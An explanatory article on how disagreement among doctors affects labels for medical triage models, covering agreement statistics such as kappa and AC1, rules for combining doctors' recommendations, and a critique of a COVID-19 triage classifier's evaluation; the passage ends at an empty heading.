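# Training medical triage models when doctors disagree about the label

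## Triage labels and how often doctors disagree about them

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it at the entrance to emergency departments and over the telephone, ambulance crews do it on the way to hospital, and software now does it for people at home who are unsure whether to seek care. One way to build such software is to collect descriptions of patients, ask doctors what each patient should do, and train a model to reproduce their recommendations. But doctors often give different recommendations for the same patient. Developers then need a rule for combining those recommendations into one label, and that rule can make the model more or less cautious.

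Triage assigns each patient a level of urgency. A group of British emergency physicians and nurses devised the Manchester Triage System in the 1990s. It has five levels, coloured from red (immediate) to blue (non-urgent). The Emergency Severity Index, the usual scheme in the United States, numbers its five levels from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Advice for people at home needs only three levels: stay at home, see a GP, or go to hospital. Levels are ordered by urgency, but the distance between them isn't fixed. *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* (Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) used the German version of the Manchester system, in which the longest permitted waits for the four levels after red are 10, 30, 90 and 120 minutes. The step from the second level to the third therefore adds 20 minutes, and the next step adds an hour. *Manchester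 Triage System*, a review by Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad (2026), gives 240 minutes for the last level.

Under-triage means assigning a patient a less urgent level than the reference standard, which is the set of answers treated as correct. The patient then waits behind others or stays at home, which can be fatal for some illnesses. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, for example, cites estimates that a tear in the aorta close to the heart kills between 0.5% and 2% of patients for each hour after symptoms begin. Over-triage means assigning a more urgent level than the reference standard. It takes up staff time and treatment space, and as Zaloznik Djordjevic and colleagues point out, the crowding can delay patients who really are in danger. The patients harmed by these delays usually can't be identified.

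Neither over-triage nor under-triage is rare. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that staff mistriaged about a third of 5.3 million adult emergency visits in the United States, and that triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients. Professional bodies generally accept more over-triage than under-triage, but the accepted rates vary. *The effectiveness of the South African Triage Toll use* (Tshitenge, Ogunbanjo and Mbuka, 2016) cites American trauma surgeons who tolerate 5% under-triage and 25–35% over-triage, and a study of the South African scale that set the limits at 10% under-triage and 15% over-triage.

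### Learning from labelled cases

Supervised learning turns such judgements into a model. Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues (2021) describe its use in hospitals in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*. Each case has features, such as age, vital signs or the patient's own words, and a label, which is the answer the model should predict. Developers fit the model to one part of the cases, the training set, so that it predicts the labels from the features as well as possible. They use a second part, the validation set, to choose between candidate models, and hold back a third, the test set, to compare the chosen model's predictions with the labels. In Hamilton and colleagues' example, an emergency-department system, the labels were events (a death, an admission to intensive care, or an operation within twelve hours). When the labels are recommendations, as in the COVID-19 triage model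 that Hasan, Levene and colleagues (2022) describe in *Monitoring COVID-19 on Social Media*, they are opinions. If the test labels are also opinions, disagreement between doctors affects both what the model learns and how it is scored.

Three scores come up repeatedly in this field. Take 100 patients, of whom the reference standard sends 20 to hospital. A model sends 25, and 15 of these are among the 20. Its precision for the hospital level is 15/25 = 0.60, the share of its hospital recommendations that the reference standard supports. Its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, the share of the hospital patients that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

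F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The five missed patients are under-triage, and the ten needless referrals are over-triage. F1 gives both errors equal weight. A second model that refers only 16 patients, 12 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and the same F1, but it misses eight patients instead of five.

Overall accuracy can also hide how often a tool underrates the sickest patients. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran two triage tools built on large language models over 10,030 emergency visits with known Emergency Severity Index levels. The better tool gave the reference level in 57.5% of visits, a less urgent one in 13.1% and a more urgent one in 29.5%, so its errors leaned toward caution overall. But it placed 67.1% of level 1 patients too low, nearly always at level 2, so its recall for the sickest patients was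 about 33%.

### How far clinicians agree

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to give several clinicians the same written cases. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Application Provides Accurate Medical Triage Advice*, Delshad, Dontaraju and Chengat (2021) did this with 50 short vignettes to test MayaMD, a symptom-checking application. For each vignette, the clinicians chose between the emergency room, urgent care within 24 hours, primary care within three days, and self-care. MayaMD's maker sponsored the study and employed one of the three authors, and another author was a consultant to the company.

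An emergency physician and a physician assistant chose the same triage level for 28 of the 50 cases. A count of the individual answers, all printed in the paper, shows that the physician chose the more urgent level in 20 of the other 22 cases, and sent 21 patients to the emergency room while the physician assistant sent six.

Delshad and colleagues then gave six emergency physicians at another health system the 26 vignettes on which the physician, the assistant and the application had not all agreed. According to the text, the six were unanimous on nine, although the printed answers appear to show eleven. Both figures overstate the disagreement to expect over ordinary patients, because these vignettes were chosen for being disputed. In four of them, the two clinicians had agreed and only the application differed. The last group, five hospital internists, provides a fairer sample because they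 answered all 50 vignettes. The printed answers show that they were unanimous on 21.

Clinicians disagreed widely on some vignettes. In one, a 70-year-old woman with no significant medical history has had pain in her arm and upper back for a day. Of the thirteen clinicians who read it, eight chose the emergency room, three urgent care, and two self-care.

The commercial interest is relevant to these figures as well as to the application's own score, because Delshad and colleagues use the variability among clinicians as an argument for relying on AI. The vignettes were also only a few sentences long, and the clinicians could not examine the patient or ask questions, which probably increased their disagreement. A doctor who labels a short text for a training set faces much the same limits.

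### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

The physician and the assistant had a raw agreement of 28/50, or 56%. Part of that is luck, since two people who assigned levels at random would sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa is the standard correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term is the share of patients the first rater assigned to a level times the share the second rater assigned to it, summed over all levels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the physician and the assistant, the chance term is 30% and kappa is about 0.37.

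Kappa can be low even when doctors usually agree, if nearly all patients belong to one level. Suppose two doctors each read 100 messages and recommend home or hospital. Both choose home for 90 patients and hospital for two, and each recommends hospital for four patients whom the other would keep at home. They agree on 92%. Each doctor chooses home for 94% of patients and hospital for 6%, so chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. Suppose the same doctors then read 100 messages from a sicker population, where they agree on home for 46 and hospital for 46 and again split evenly on the other eight. They still agree on 92%, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.84.

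| Population | Both say home | Both say hospital | They differ | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few serious cases | 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Half serious cases | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat the low value as a paradox of kappa and favour another coefficient, Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, for which *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives the formula:

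chance agreement = [1 / (Q − 1)] × Σ π(1 − π)

Here Q is the number of levels, π is the share of patients put in a given level, averaged across raters, and the sum runs over the levels. In the first population, AC1's chance term is 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. As the share of patients in one level approaches 1, AC1's chance term falls towards 0, while kappa's rises towards 1.

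*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that kappa and AC1 values are not comparable and that the usual verbal grades for kappa ("moderate", "substantial") do not apply to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one set of psychiatric ratings gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

For triage, the low kappa is more than an artefact. In the first population, ten patients each had at least one doctor who wanted them in hospital, but the doctors agreed on only two of the ten. Raw agreement and AC1 are high because most patients were easy, while kappa is low because the doctors hardly agreed about the rest, who are the patients for whom triage exists. A study that reports only one coefficient leaves out either the high agreement on easy patients or the low agreement on the others.

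Agreement in recent figures from emergency care is no better than in the vignettes. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026) had nurses and paediatricians in Istanbul independently rate 1,505 children on the Emergency Severity Index. The nurses and paediatricians gave the same level to 53.1% of the children, with a kappa of 0.42. The nurses gave a less urgent rating than the paediatricians in 34.5% of cases and a more urgent one in 12.4%. Aygun and colleagues treated the paediatricians' ratings as correct but did not measure how well the paediatricians agreed with one another.

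*Agreement between EMS provider-assigned prehospital triage and initial emergency department triage* (Kim, Moon and Paek, 2026) compared the triage levels that Korean ambulance crews and hospital staff gave to the same 4,729 arrivals. The levels matched for 47.7% of children and 52.8% of adults, with kappas of 0.18 and 0.30. AC1, another measure of agreement, was higher for both groups. Most mismatches were between neighbouring levels, and only about 7% of arrivals received levels two or more apart. Some patients' conditions may have changed on the way to hospital, but nurses also disagree about written cases, which cannot change. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 vignettes to 34 Swedish ambulance nurses. The nurses agreed unanimously on three vignettes, and their ratings of nine others covered all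 four available levels.

Those comparisons involve nurses and ambulance crews, but doctors do not seem to agree with each other much more. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* reports a kappa of 0.22 between two ophthalmologists judging urgency. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test set for AI triage, classes 217 of its 667 cases as ambiguous, based on ratings of each case by five emergency physicians.

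In the study by Masanneck and colleagues, two experienced instructors in the Manchester system reached a weighted kappa of 0.82, a measure of agreement that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. In the ambulance comparison by Kim and colleagues, weighted kappa was only 0.27 and 0.40. The instructors' long training in one shared set of flowcharts may explain the gap, though working from tidy written cases may also have made it easier for them to agree.

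### Belief and risk attitude

A recommendation combines a belief about how likely serious illness is with a risk attitude, which is how much over-triage a person accepts to avoid one case of under-triage.

Two doctors might both put the chance that the woman with pain in her arm and back is having a heart attack at 10%, yet choose differently because they disagree about how bad a miss would be. If a needless trip to hospital counts as one unit of harm, sending her in has an expected harm of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. The first doctor thinks a missed heart attack is as bad as 20 needless trips, so keeping her at home has an expected harm of 0.10 × 20 = 2, and this doctor says hospital. The second thinks a miss is as bad as five trips, which lowers the expected harm of keeping her at home to 0.5, and says home. A third doctor might agree with the first about how bad a miss is but put the chance of a heart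 attack at 2%. The expected harm is then 0.4 for home and 0.98 for hospital, so this doctor also says home. The second and third doctors give the same answer even though they disagree about both the chance of a heart attack and the harm of missing one.

Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, also separate judgement from the threshold for acting on it in their model of telephone triage. Each nurse judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a call belongs in the urgent category, and sends an emergency vehicle if the judgement exceeds a personal threshold. Two nurses who both judge a call at 0.6 will act differently if their thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7. The judgement is a degree of urgency, which is close to, but not quite the same as, a probability of serious illness. Among 21 nurses in Venice, most of the estimated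 thresholds lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and four fell slightly outside that range.

The label "hospital" reflects both a doctor's beliefs about the possible diagnoses and their willingness to risk a miss, and the MayaMD vignettes show how little of either can be recovered from the label. Delshad and colleagues attribute the assistant's different answers largely to less rigorous thinking about possible diagnoses. But a greater willingness to risk a miss would have produced the same lopsided pattern, and we cannot tell the two explanations apart from the fifty pairs of answers.

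## What averaging and rounding do to a set of recommendations

Most training methods need one label per patient, so a developer with several doctors' answers has to combine them first. For their COVID-19 triage model, Hasan and colleagues coded "stay at home" as 1, "send to a GP" as 2 and "send to hospital" as 3, took the mean of the doctors' codes, and rounded it to a whole number. They called rounding up risk-averse and rounding down risk-tolerant. Applied to the same codes, the main aggregation rules are:

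- Ceiling (risk-averse): the mean, rounded up to the next whole number unless it already is one.
- Floor (risk-tolerant): the mean, rounded down in the same way.
- Nearest integer: the whole number closest to the mean.
- Median: the middle answer in order of urgency.
- Majority: the level that more than half of the doctors chose, if there is one.
- Maximum: the most urgent level that any doctor chose.

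If two doctors say GP (2) and one says hospital (3), the mean is 7/3, or about 2.33. The ceiling and the maximum give hospital, while the other four rules give GP. Whether rounding up gives the more urgent label depends on the numbering. On the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent level, the ceiling gives the tolerant label.

With only two options, all of these rules amount to counting votes. If home is coded as 0 and send as 1, the mean is the share of doctors who said send. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) uses this general form for photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for eye damage caused by diabetes. The paper converts each grade to a yes or no on whether the patient needs a specialist, and the combined answer is yes if the mean is greater than a cut-off R. An R of 0 gives the ceiling, since one yes is enough. An R of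 0.5 gives majority vote, and an R just below 1 gives the floor, which requires every doctor to say yes.

Raghu and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5 for their main results and report the same conclusions with 0.3 and 0.4. On a small panel, some of these cut-offs are equivalent. Three doctors can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so 0.4 and 0.5 both require two votes, and 0.3 requires one, which is the same as taking the ceiling. With ten doctors, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 require four, five and six votes respectively.

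*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) merges two annotators' labels for the same image. Its OR rule, which it calls optimistic, settles any conflict that involves a positive finding as positive. Its AND rule, which it calls conservative, requires both annotators to say positive. These names can mislead when applied to triage labels. In triage, the OR rule is the conservative one and the AND rule is the optimistic one, because the cautious choice is to act on a single warning.

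### The 27 possible answers of three doctors

Three doctors each choosing one of three levels can answer in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. None of the rules depends on which doctor gave which answer, so the table groups the 27 combinations into ten rows and shows how many orderings each row covers.

| Answers | Orderings | Mean | Floor | Nearest | Median | Majority | Ceiling | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
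| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Home | Home | Home | Home | Home | Home |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 1.33 | Home | Home | Home | Home | GP | GP |
| 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 1.67 | Home | GP | Home | Home | GP | Hospital |
| 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.67 | Home | GP | GP | GP | GP | GP |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 2.00 | GP | GP | GP | None | GP | Hospital |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2.00 | GP | GP | GP | GP | GP | GP |
| 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 2.33 | GP | GP | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
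| 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 2.33 | GP | GP | GP | GP | Hospital | Hospital |
| 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2.67 | GP | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 3.00 | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

The doctors are unanimous in three of the 27 cases. In 18 of the other 24, the floor and the ceiling give different labels. The remaining six are the orderings of (1, 2, 3), whose mean is exactly 2 and needs no rounding. Across all 27 cases, the floor gives hospital in one, the nearest integer in four, the median in seven, the ceiling in ten and the maximum in 19. In practice, some of the 27 cases occur far more often than others, so these counts are not frequencies.

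In many rows a single doctor determines the label. With the ceiling, one vote for hospital outweighs two for the GP in (2, 2, 3). With the floor, the doctor who recommends the least urgent care can decide the label. One vote for the GP outweighs two for hospital in (2, 3, 3), and one vote for home outweighs two for the GP in (1, 2, 2).

But rounding the mean up doesn't always produce the most worried doctor's recommendation. The votes (1, 2, 3) have a mean of 2, so the label is GP even though one doctor chose hospital. Because home is coded as 1, GP as 2 and hospital as 3, the mean exceeds 2 only if hospital votes outnumber home votes, however many doctors vote GP. If 99 doctors said GP and one said hospital, the label would be hospital, but one more doctor who said home would change it back to GP. Under the maximum, a single hospital vote makes the label hospital regardless of the other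 votes, so a developer who wants one such vote to be enough needs the maximum rather than the rounded-up mean.

Averaging can also produce a label that nobody recommended. In (1, 1, 3), two doctors think the patient can stay at home and one thinks the patient needs a hospital, but the ceiling of the average gives GP. The floor gives GP for (1, 3, 3), and rounding to the nearest integer gives GP for both. This may be a sensible compromise, because a GP can examine the patient and refer them on. But in the first case, if the doctor who chose hospital suspected a stroke, a GP appointment would delay hospital care, and if the other two were right, the appointment would be unnecessary.

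*DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal advice scored by panels of three judges, uses the median for this reason. When two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's verdict. In the two categories that depend most on judgement about the particular case, using the mean would have changed more than half of the three-judge scores by more than 0.05. An averaged triage label can't summarise a split panel the way a score of 0.67 can, because rounding turns it into an instruction to see a GP.

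Majority vote never produces a level that no rater chose, but it gives no answer for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, so it needs a fallback. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) had three radiologists grade the severity of wrong answers, took the majority, and used the median where there was none. With three raters, this is the same as always using the median, because when two agree, their rating is the median. *Synthetic Sampling for Multi-Class Malignancy Prediction* (2018) used the most common of four radiologists' ratings, or the mean rounded up if two ratings tied. That fallback can still produce a compromise that no radiologist chose, since ratings of 2, 2, 4 and 4 become 3.

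A tie-breaking rule can also add caution. *AcuityBench* labels each case with the median of five physicians' ratings, which favors neither higher nor lower severity. It collects five answers per case from each AI model, keeps the most frequent, and resolves ties toward the more severe level. If a model's answers are "monitor at home" twice, "emergency department" twice and something else once, its final answer is recorded as "emergency department".

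The effect of this choice depends on how often doctors disagree, and it has been measured for lung nodules. The LIDC is a public collection of more than 1,000 chest scans, in which up to four radiologists rated each nodule from 1 (probably benign) to 5 (probably malignant). Researchers usually combine the ratings, treat results below 3 as benign and above 3 as malignant, and discard nodules at exactly 3. In *The Pitfalls of Sample Selection*, Baltatzis, Bintsi and colleagues (2021) compared the median and the mean on the same ratings. The median gave 376 benign and 357 malignant nodules, while the mean gave 559 and 451, or 277 more in total. For instance, if four radiologists answer 2, 3, 3 and 3, the median is 3 and the nodule is discarded, but the mean is 2.75, so the nodule counts as benign.

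The radiologists leaned only slightly toward one label on the extra nodules, which Baltatzis and colleagues consider harder to classify. The best accuracy they reported was 90.9% on a set labelled by the median and 84.4% on one labelled by the mean. Part of that gap may be because the two sets also came from different selections of scans. This doesn't affect the comparison of label counts, where only the labelling rule changed.

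### The distance between levels

Averaging recommendations coded as 1, 2 and 3 treats the step from home to GP as equal to the step from GP to hospital. Nothing in the doctors' answers supports this, because they chose between three courses of action and the developer assigned the numbers afterwards.

Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the five ordered levels of a questionnaire rating could be labelled A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing any information, so it is unclear what their average means. Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to average such ratings, and some defend it, especially for scales that add up many related questions. Syiem and Velloso report much wider agreement that averaging is not justified for answers to a single question, and a triage recommendation is an answer to a single question.

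Suppose a developer thinks that going to hospital is a much bigger step than seeing a GP, and codes the levels as 1, 2 and 5. The ceiling now means the next level at or above the mean, and the floor the next level at or below it. The doctors' answers are the same as before, but these labels change:

| Answers | Orderings | Rule | Label with codes 1, 2, 3 | Label with codes 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
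| Home, home, hospital | 3 | Floor | Home | GP |
| Home, home, hospital | 3 | Ceiling | GP | Hospital |
| Home, GP, hospital | 6 | Ceiling | GP | Hospital |
| Home, hospital, hospital | 3 | Nearest | GP | Hospital |

The ceiling changes in nine of the 27 cases, and now agrees with the maximum in every one. The floor and the nearest integer change in three cases each.

The general condition shows what the code for hospital does. If that code is h, a hospital vote lies h − 2 above the GP level, and a home vote still lies 1 below it. The ceiling therefore gives hospital when

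(h − 2) × (number of hospital votes) > number of home votes

With h = 3, one home vote is enough to cancel a hospital vote. With h = 5 it takes three, so the other two doctors on a panel of three cannot cancel one. The choice of h therefore determines how much a hospital vote counts relative to a home vote, which sets part of the label's caution before anyone decides which way to round. A developer could choose h deliberately, based on the harm that each kind of error does, but the codes 1, 2 and 3 usually just follow the order of the options on a form.

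The permitted waits in the German Manchester system show the same effect. If two nurses choose the second level (10 minutes) and one chooses the fourth (90 minutes), the mean of the level numbers is 2.67, and rounding toward urgency gives the second level. The mean of the permitted waits is about 37 minutes, and rounding that toward urgency gives the third level. The same "risk-averse" rule therefore permits a wait of 10 minutes or 30, depending on whether level numbers or waits are averaged.

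The median avoids the problem. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, a paper on surveys of well-being, points out that the median depends only on order, so any recoding that keeps the levels in the same order leaves the median answer unchanged. The same is true of the majority and the maximum, because neither uses distances. The median's drawback is that it ignores how far the outvoted doctor was from the others. If two doctors say home, the median is home whether the third says GP or hospital. A mean can reflect that difference, which is a reason to use one, but rounding the mean up with codes 1, 2 and 3 removes it, since the result is GP in both cases.

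### The number of doctors on the panel

What the ceiling and the floor mean also depends on the size of the panel, which varies. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies in which a panel of experts decided the diagnosis. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three. The largest panel had nine.

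Take the simple choice between home and send, and suppose that each of n doctors independently says send with probability p. The ceiling gives send unless all of them say home, and the floor gives send only if all of them say send:

P(ceiling gives send) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(floor gives send) = pⁿ

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, combine diagnostic tests with formulas of the same form, for protocols that treat a patient after any positive result or only after all results are positive. For a patient whom each doctor would send with probability 0.2, they give:

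| Doctors | Floor gives send | Majority gives send | Ceiling gives send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.0000005 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The patient and the doctors' habits are the same in every row. With the ceiling, three doctors send this patient about half the time, and five doctors send them about two times in three. With the floor, the chance falls from 8 in 1,000 with three doctors to about 3 in 10,000 with five. A developer who adds two doctors to make the labels more reliable therefore also makes them more cautious under the ceiling, or more tolerant of risk under the floor. Changing the number of votes required doesn't fully correct for this, because no vote count on a panel of five reproduces the 0.49 that the ceiling gives on a panel of three. The probability is 0.67 if one vote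 for send is required and 0.26 if two are.

The floor is just as sensitive to the number of doctors when patients look ill. If each doctor would send a patient with probability 0.8, the floor keeps that patient at home 49% of the time with three doctors and 67% of the time with five.

Panel size can vary within one data set. The training photographs used by Raghu and colleagues typically had one to three grades each, and the lung nodules had one to four. A ceiling rule applied to such data would label a case more cautiously only because more doctors had looked at it.

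These probabilities assume that doctors' answers are independent for a given patient, and that every patient is equally likely to prompt a "send". If doctors always agreed, every entry in the table would be 0.20, whatever the panel's size. At the opposite extreme, two tests could always contradict each other. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that a rule that accepts any positive result would then never miss a sick patient and never clear a healthy one. Doctors who read the same message probably fall between independence and full agreement. Suppose half of the patients are so clearly well that no doctor would send them, and each doctor would send any of the others with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.2, and panel size still affects the ceiling, but less. The ceiling now gives "send" for 39% of patients with three doctors and 46% with five, instead of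 49% and 67%. The floor gives "send" for 3.2% and 0.5%.

Pooling more opinions can reduce both missed cases and false alarms if the cut-off suits the doctors' error rates. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested this on 182 mammograms with known outcomes that 101 radiologists had read independently. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. The researchers drew random groups of radiologists and recalled a woman if the share of votes for recall reached a threshold, called a quorum. According to the theory they cite, pooling helps when the quorum lies between the average radiologist's two recall rates. With a quorum tuned to find more cancers, groups of five found 86.1% of them at about the same false alarm rate as a single reader. With a quorum tuned to reduce false alarms, they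 cut the rate to 22.6% and found about as many cancers as a single reader.

On a panel of five, the ceiling recalls a woman if any radiologist votes to recall her, and the floor recalls her only if all five do, so both fall outside that range. If the five radiologists voted independently and each had the average rates, the ceiling would recall 99.9% of the women with cancer and 87% of those without. The floor would recall only 0.4% of the women without cancer, but it would miss about three in four cancers.

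## A COVID-19 triage model trained on eleven versions of the label

Hasan and colleagues applied both roundings to real recommendations and trained the same kind of classifier on each result. They used a small support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, whereas newer triage tools such as those tested by Heerschap and colleagues run on large language models. The scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the effect of the labelling rule on them is still relevant because it comes from how the researchers built the test.

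Their stated aim was to monitor how severe and how common COVID-19 was in the population, and they say the system should not guide decisions about individuals. The first preprint, *Triage and diagnosis of COVID-19 from medical social media* (Hasan, Fromson and colleagues, 2021), omits that restriction and presents the work as a response to the need to help medical staff diagnose and triage patients.

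### The posts and the doctors

The researchers collected posts about COVID-19 from the public forum Patient, dated April to June 2020. They removed user names and duplicates, then randomly selected 500 posts, averaging about 130 words each. In the example they print, the writer is on day 27 of symptoms and reports pain on deep breathing, a dry cough, severe fatigue and asthma. An antibiotic from the GP had not helped.

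The first author highlighted the symptoms in each post, along with their severity, duration and location in the body. Three doctors then read the highlighted posts independently. For each post, they chose between home, GP and hospital, rated the chance of COVID-19 from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and said whether the highlighted text was enough for their decision. On average, the doctors found it sufficient in 85% of posts. The triage model received only the highlighted information, so in the other 15% the label may depend on information missing from the model's input.

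All three were junior doctors who had moved to COVID-19 wards during the first wave, and all three are co-authors of the paper. They had little training in the new disease, and they couldn't question the people who wrote the posts. The paper calls them A, B and C, and reports how often each pair agreed:

| Pair | Triage: raw agreement | Triage: kappa | Triage: AC1 | COVID-19 rating: raw agreement | COVID-19 rating: kappa | COVID-19 rating: AC1 |
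|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On triage, kappa is far below AC1 for every pair. Hasan and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the imbalance between levels and describe the AC1 values as moderate to substantial agreement, using a verbal scale designed for kappa. They were less favourable in the first preprint, where they reported weighted kappas of 0.17 to 0.46 for triage and said that the standard measures did not show high agreement. The raw agreement figures for triage also changed, from 0.74 to 0.80 in the preprint to 0.63 to 0.77 in the published paper, although the classification scores are identical. They don't mention the change in the published paper.

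The published figures can also be used to estimate how often each doctor chose home, which the paper's text doesn't give. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives 0.53 for A and B, 0.57 for B and C, and 0.68 for A and C. If home was the most common answer, these values fit home shares of about 77% for A, 61% for B and 86% for C, give or take a few points for rounding. B would then have sent 39% of the patients to a GP or hospital, and C 14%.

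Hasan and colleagues think the doctors probably differed in how much risk they would tolerate. That may be right, but B may also have thought more of these people were seriously ill. We can't tell from the COVID-19 ratings, because a patient can be likely to have COVID-19 and still be safe at home. Of the pairs of doctors, A and C agreed most often about where to send patients and least often about whether they had the disease.

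### Eleven label sets and two classifiers

The researchers made eleven sets of labels for the same posts from the three doctors' answers. Three sets each contain one doctor's answers. The other eight contain averages for each pair of doctors and for all three together, with one set rounded up and one rounded down in each case. For a pair, the rounding matters only when the two answers are neighbouring levels, since home and hospital average to GP either way.

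The researchers turned each post into a list of numbers for the classifier. The shorter version of the list has one entry for each of the 871 symptom phrases found in the posts: 1 if the symptom is present, −1 if the writer says it is absent, and 0 if the post doesn't mention it. *Extracting Health Information from Social Media* (Hasan, 2022), the first author's doctoral thesis, describes a longer version that records a severity from 1 to 5 and a duration in weeks for each symptom, and whether the post mentions each of 110 body parts. This version has 1,852 numbers per post, and there are only 500 posts.

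A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two groups of cases with the widest possible margin. Because it separates only two groups at a time, the researchers used two in sequence. The first separates "stay at home" from "send", which combines GP and hospital. The second uses only the posts labelled "send" and separates GP from hospital.

The researchers scored the two stages separately and gave no score for the complete three-level recommendation. If the first stage wrongly keeps a hospital patient at home, that mistake doesn't lower the second-stage score.

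These are the results for the longer list of features, with the symptoms marked by hand. The second column shows how many posts in the test set had the label "hospital".

| Labels | Hospital cases | First stage: precision | First stage: recall | First stage: F1 | Second stage: precision | Second stage: recall | Second stage: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
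| B | 12 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| C | 0 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | – | – | – |
| A and B, rounded up | 14 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| A and B, rounded down | 5 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| B and C, rounded up | 6 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| B and C, rounded down | 0 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.92 | – | – | – |
| A and C, rounded up | 5 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
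| A and C, rounded down | 0 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| All three, rounded up | 9 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| All three, rounded down | 0 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.93 | – | – | – |

The first-stage F1 is higher when the labels are rounded down, both for every pair of doctors and for the full panel. With all three doctors, it is 0.93 when the labels are rounded down and 0.73 when they are rounded up. The results are nearly the same with the shorter list of features (0.94 and 0.71) and with symptoms extracted by software (0.93 and 0.72). Hasan and colleagues conclude that risk-tolerant models generally perform better. They could not report second-stage scores for the four label sets with no hospital cases in the test set.

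### Different labels in each test

Each of the two models was tested on labels made by its own rule, so the F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.73 don't show that the risk-tolerant model is better or safer. If one doctor chooses home and two choose GP, a prediction of home is correct by the rounded-down label but is under-triage by the rounded-up one.

Rounding the full panel's average up labels nine test cases as needing hospital. Rounding it down labels none, so the rounded-down labels can't be used to test whether a model recognises patients who need hospital.

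Even the risk-averse labels leave out some of the doctors' concern. The counts are consistent with all eleven label sets sharing the same test posts. Assuming they do, A chose hospital for ten posts and B for twelve. Combining A's and B's labels and rounding down gives five hospital cases, which are the posts where both chose hospital. At least one of them therefore chose hospital for 10 + 12 − 5 = 17 posts, while C never did. Rounding up keeps the hospital label for nine of the 17 and changes the other eight to GP.

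A developer who chose the labelling rule by F1 would round down every time in this study. But rounding down also makes the test easier, because it moves disputed cases into the level that was already the most common. A fair comparison would score all the models against one reference standard, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

### A check on the second-stage scores

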